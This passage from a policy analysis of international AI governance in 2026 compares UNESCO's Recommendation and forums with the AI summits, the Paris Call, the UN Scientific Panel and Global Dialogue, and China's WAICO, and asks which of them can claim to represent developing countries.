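UNESCO's member states wrote the Recommendation in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and did not treat the most capable models as a separate class. Some of its provisions still apply to them, including that developers should prevent safety and security risks throughout a system's life, and that humans should make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. The longer-term risk it describes is that AI could unsettle people's sense of their own agency and dignity. It has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities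 and no procedure for a model that escapes control.

The Riyadh forum did not fill this gap. The requests reported from it concerned national strategies and the needs of developing countries.

The two subjects overlap. A system that behaves unpredictably can cause both discrimination and catastrophe, and independent testing and human oversight help guard against both. The ministers in Seoul noted that safety tests should take account of different cultures and languages. UNESCO's readiness assessment in Senegal describes farming tools that failed in rural areas because they were built on urban, French-language data, and a safeguard tested only in English might fail in the same way.

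### Access to companies or to ministries

States needed an invitation from the host government to attend Bletchley, whereas every UNESCO member state had a vote on the Recommendation in the General Conference. The summits have since become much broader. The New Delhi declaration was endorsed by 86 countries, roughly as many as sent people to UNESCO's forum in Bangkok. But the host still decides whom to invite, and the series has no constitution that gives anyone a right to attend or requires anyone to report afterwards.

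Selecting the guests let Britain bring together the heads of the leading AI companies and a few governments, and ask the companies for access to their unreleased models. UNESCO's forum has attracted some large firms, and Microsoft signed the pledges at both Kranj and Seoul. But the Kranj pledge covered ethical AI in general, and UNESCO has no institute that could test a frontier model if a company offered one.

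UNESCO's advantage over the summits is its access to ministries. A readiness assessment involves far more contact with a government than a two-day summit does, and the summits have no permanent secretariat to do such work. Each summit's host chooses the theme, so Switzerland could return severe risks to the top of the agenda in 2027 or keep New Delhi's priorities.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

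Some governments acted before the Geneva meeting. On 21 September 2026, four days after the Riyadh forum closed, leaders of more than 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for humans to keep control of the most advanced models, in an appeal published by the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (2026), they asked for safety tests before deployment and independent evaluations, and suggested studying an international oversight mechanism. The signatories included Germany, Canada and South Africa, but not the United States, China, India, Britain or France.

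France then organised its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, mostly by video. It is separate from the 2025 Paris summit and much closer in subject to Bletchley. The full text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, a stage of research that the Framework Convention largely exempts. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and both governments and developers promised to share warnings about serious incidents.

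The lists of signatories conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI) and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Japan's Sakana AI. Canada described the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the three countries may have signed late. Britain's position is the least certain, because 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that the prime minister joined the meeting but does not mention a signature. The wording also seems to have changed late, since the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the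 urgent priorities and the Canadian version does not.

The United States did not sign the declaration, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak. It sets no common limit on acceptable risk and no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. The Seoul commitments also lack both, but they required each company to define a limit for itself.

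### Did the summits leave safety without a home?

The summits' change of subject has made the forum less distinctive as a place to talk. Governments can now discuss access, jobs and the environment at a meeting that attracts more heads of government and more company chiefs than the forum does. The summits also include the United States, which endorsed the New Delhi declaration but is leaving UNESCO at the end of 2026. However, the summit series has no real equivalent to UNESCO's work between forums, such as helping ministries draft laws.

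Others think the greater loss has been to safety. The Paris Call supports this view, because its signatories traced their work back to Seoul, the G7 and the UN Security Council, and did not mention the Paris or New Delhi summits. They did not mention UNESCO either. Safety work has continued in the testing institutes, in Bengio's report and inside the companies, but governments have had to arrange new meetings to make political commitments about it, with a different group of signatories each time.

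Neither the United States nor China, the two countries with the strongest AI developers, has signed the September appeal or the Paris Call. Bletchley is still the only summit at which both endorsed a text mainly about severe harm from frontier AI. UNESCO is poorly placed to bring them back together on that subject, since it cannot test the models and will soon have only one of the two as a member.

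## Do UNESCO or the newer UN bodies speak for the Global South?

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

The initiatives were the OECD's AI Principles, the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Framework Convention, a 2022 declaration by GPAI ministers, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. The seven countries in all of them are the members of the G7, and no other country could have been in all of them because one was the G7's own. The figure of 118 is more informative, since it includes 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but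 none of the 29 in the Western group.

The Advisory Body left UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI out of the count. With the Recommendation included, almost every country would have been in at least one initiative. The finding is therefore about intergovernmental groups outside the UN, but others have quoted it more broadly. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) said that 118 countries "remain excluded" from existing international initiatives. By then Thailand, one of the 118, had signed the Paris summit statement.

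### From seven proposals to two new bodies

The Advisory Body made seven proposals: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for AI data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It also discussed an international AI agency but did not propose one.

Governments took up the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. The UN has since opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which resembles the proposed AI office but covers all digital policy. The fund has made the least progress, and developing countries were still asking for it in July 2026.

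The UN General Assembly set the rules for both new bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025). The Scientific Panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. It publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

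The Panel's preliminary report came out a week before the first Global Dialogue. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

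The Global Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. The Advisory Body wanted it to meet twice as often. It covers only civilian AI and does not negotiate agreements. Its two co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, write a summary afterwards. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and Tanner and colleagues say all 193 UN members took part. All 193 were entitled to attend, but around 30 apparently did not.

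The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the Co-Chairs saw agreement emerging on four points: AI could help development if countries build the capacity to use it; gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Governments did not vote on these observations.

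### Does the Dialogue compete with UNESCO?

The General Assembly gave the Dialogue much of the same subject matter as UNESCO's forum. The Dialogue's remit includes human rights and the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" of AI. Like UNESCO, it is open to almost every state. A ministry with a small travel budget could reasonably decide that it needs to attend only one of the two meetings.

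UNESCO is also one of the Dialogue's organisers. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) lists the joint secretariat's members as the ITU, UNESCO, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's office. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the first session. The Advisory Body had already suggested using UNESCO's forum as one of several specialised meetings that could feed into a UN dialogue.

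There is more evidence of competition for visibility than of open conflict. The ITU held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" on 10 July 2025, less than seven weeks before the General Assembly created one with almost the same name. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU then offered its meeting's results as "valuable input" for the new one. Both the ITU and UNESCO helped to run the Assembly's dialogue in Geneva, but they also kept their own meetings. In July 2026 the ITU launched a commission on AI with heads of state and technology executives, and UNESCO held its Riyadh forum ten weeks after the Geneva dialogue.

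UNESCO has lost none of its mandate so far. The General Assembly encouraged UN agencies to take the Dialogue's work into account "within their respective mandates and resources", which leaves UNESCO in charge of the Recommendation and the readiness assessments. Its place in the secretariat is less secure, because the ITU described the coordinating role as applying to the first session. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology.

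Money is a more likely source of friction. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and Camelli and de Mooij confirm that the UN allocated no new regular budget. Agencies therefore have to lend staff whom they already pay. The Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions to fund travel by delegates from developing countries, and it may ask the same donors who finance UNESCO's assessments. There is no public sign that it has diverted a grant away from UNESCO.

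### Four tests of the claim to represent the South

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) now competes with UNESCO and the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue ended. Guterres attended the signing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, after later signatures. President Xi Jinping said that WAICO answered "the call of the Global South" (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*).

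Four questions help in judging such claims: who may join, who sets the agenda, who attends and who receives help.

The venues differ little in who may join. UNESCO and the Dialogue are open to nearly every state, and WAICO is too in principle. Only India's summit was by invitation. GPAI, unlike WAICO, requires members to commit to human rights. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, predicted before the signing that WAICO would share few members with GPAI and would draw mainly on countries missing from Western-led bodies. Both predictions have held up. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organisations, and most of WAICO's members were among the Advisory Body's 118 countries.

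**Who sets the agenda.** UNESCO's members had equal votes on the Recommendation, but UNESCO prepares each forum with the host government. Developing countries hosted the last two forums. The Dialogue has two co-chairs with equal powers, one of them from a developing country, and they consulted widely for six months. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. There is less evidence that developing countries influenced the result. In April the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries at the UN, asked for discussion of a global fund and of AI's environmental effects. The Co-Chairs' four areas of agreement include investment, but not a global fund or environmental effects.

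India chose the themes of its own summit, and China has shaped WAICO from the start. WAICO's members sit on its decision-making council, so they could eventually change its direction. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will be pluralist or spread Chinese-led standards.

The Dialogue does best on attendance, with 163 countries compared with about 90 at UNESCO's Bangkok forum. Geneva has an advantage because most governments already have diplomats there. The Group of 77 asked the Co-Chairs to avoid overlapping sessions, since many of its delegations are too small to attend two at once, and asked what had happened to the promised travel support. Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence of the United States" from Geneva, but according to Tanner and colleagues, a White House adviser did speak there.

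UNESCO has given developing countries the most help, through its readiness assessments, although richer donors pay for much of that work and so influence how far it extends. The Dialogue gives no help itself. India's summit produced voluntary schemes for sharing AI applications. China has promised AI centres in Southeast Asia, the Arab states, Africa and Latin America, along with 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year for much of the world. It is too early to say how many people China has trained.

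UNESCO therefore has a stronger claim to serve developing countries, though the Dialogue can better claim to bring them together. Developing countries have not authorized either one to speak for them. The Group of 77 comes closer to having that authority because its members agree on its statements.

### Thailand and Kenya on the lists

A country's position can look very different from one venue to the next. Thailand co-hosted UNESCO's forum in 2025, and UNESCO's assessment of Kenya is one of its more revealing ones.

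| Venue | Thailand | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Member | Member |
| GPAI | Not a member; seeking to join the OECD | Not a member |
| Framework Convention | Cannot sign yet | Cannot sign yet |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Signed | Signed |
| G7 summit, June 2026 | Not a partner country | Partner country |
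| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Entitled to attend | Entitled to attend |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Not on the list of members | Founding member |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

UNESCO and the Dialogue are the only venues in the table that both Kenya and Thailand have a right to take part in. Kenya, the poorer of the two, appears on more of the other venues' lists. The Advisory Body counted 118 countries, including Thailand, that took part in none of the seven initiatives. Kenya was one of only six African countries that had taken part in any, because of Bletchley and Seoul. Host governments evidently consider more than wealth or need when they invite countries. Britain wanted a small meeting that included some African governments, and Kenya was one of those it chose.

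Neither Kenya nor Thailand has committed itself to one side. Kenya took part in the G7 summit in France as a partner country and signed the WAICO agreement a month later. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at China's AI conference in Shanghai the day after the signing and praised Chinese leadership in AI, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs joins the Thai delegation* (2026). The ministry did not mention Thailand signing the agreement. Thailand is also applying to join the OECD with Japan's support, the ministry says.

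### What developing countries asked for

In Geneva, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, regulators and research centres instead of one-off training courses. The Group also wanted working arrangements to finance this on a voluntary basis. It asked for the Dialogue to connect governments with practical help and for UN bodies to coordinate their work better.

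The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, went further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It called for governments to treat the data used to train AI as a "sovereign resource", so that countries could control its extraction and share in the profits. It also called for mandatory technology transfer, a role for developing countries in writing AI standards and safety tests, and the global fund. A voluntary forum cannot compel technology transfer, and the companies that own the technology have little reason to agree to it.

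UNESCO's assessments meet part of the Group of 77's demand, but the group also asked for electricity, data centres and computing power, which UNESCO was never set up to provide. According to ITU figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij, more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub.

Aneja and Gupta question the request for more access to AI. They object to the assumption that access is always good for a country, and ask which companies and investors gain from it. A ministry that buys an unreliable system for its farmers has gained access but may be worse off. The South Centre partly agrees, since it argued that access without the ability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". It differs from Aneja and Gupta on whether governments should first ask if they need the technology at all.

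### The missing words "human rights"

In October 2026 EJIL: Talk! pointed out that the Group of 77's Geneva statement does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. If the Group speaks for the Global South, this suggests that developing countries care less about the values on which UNESCO built its Recommendation.

The evidence for that is mixed. In the same statement the Group called for transparency, human oversight and safeguards against discrimination, which are also in the Recommendation. Two months earlier the Group of 77 had asked countries to carry out risk analysis "based on the UNESCO principles". It had also criticised the misuse of AI for surveillance and said that voluntary approaches alone were insufficient, a criticism that also applies to UNESCO's text.

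The omission does not divide North from South neatly either. EJIL: Talk! notes that Japan's statement also left out human rights. Uruguay included them when it spoke for itself. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) statement was "grounded in international human rights law". A text for more than 130 governments, many of them authoritarian, tends to leave out whatever any of them dislikes, so the Group's omission is weak evidence of what each member thinks.

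Civil society groups also speak for the South. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that two coalitions of these groups called for "a South-led AI paradigm" before the Dialogue, one that would promote both development and human rights. The ITU reported that governments were the only group in the written consultations to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. People whose government uses AI to watch its critics may have different priorities from the ambassador who represents them in Geneva.

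### Countries with different interests

The term "Global South" also covers states that compete with each other. China belongs to the coalition Uruguay spoke for, yet it has far more AI computing power than any other member. Russia, which few people count as part of the Global South, joined WAICO partly to promote its own AI abroad, its deputy prime minister told reporters. India stayed out of WAICO and joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, while Kazakhstan joined both. El Salvador also joined Pax Silica, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue.

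Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO and Pax Silica were "not necessarily at odds". This position is sensible for a middle-sized country, which can take training from one side and investment from the other. It also casts doubt on any single claim to represent the South. Developing countries broadly agree that they lack money, computing power and influence over standards, but they disagree about whom to rely on for these and how far outsiders should comment on their use of AI.

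On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The obvious place to start is the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, because its co-chairs have been told to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. The General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the Dialogue during its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Developing countries will probably want the fund to be offered before they agree to any oversight.
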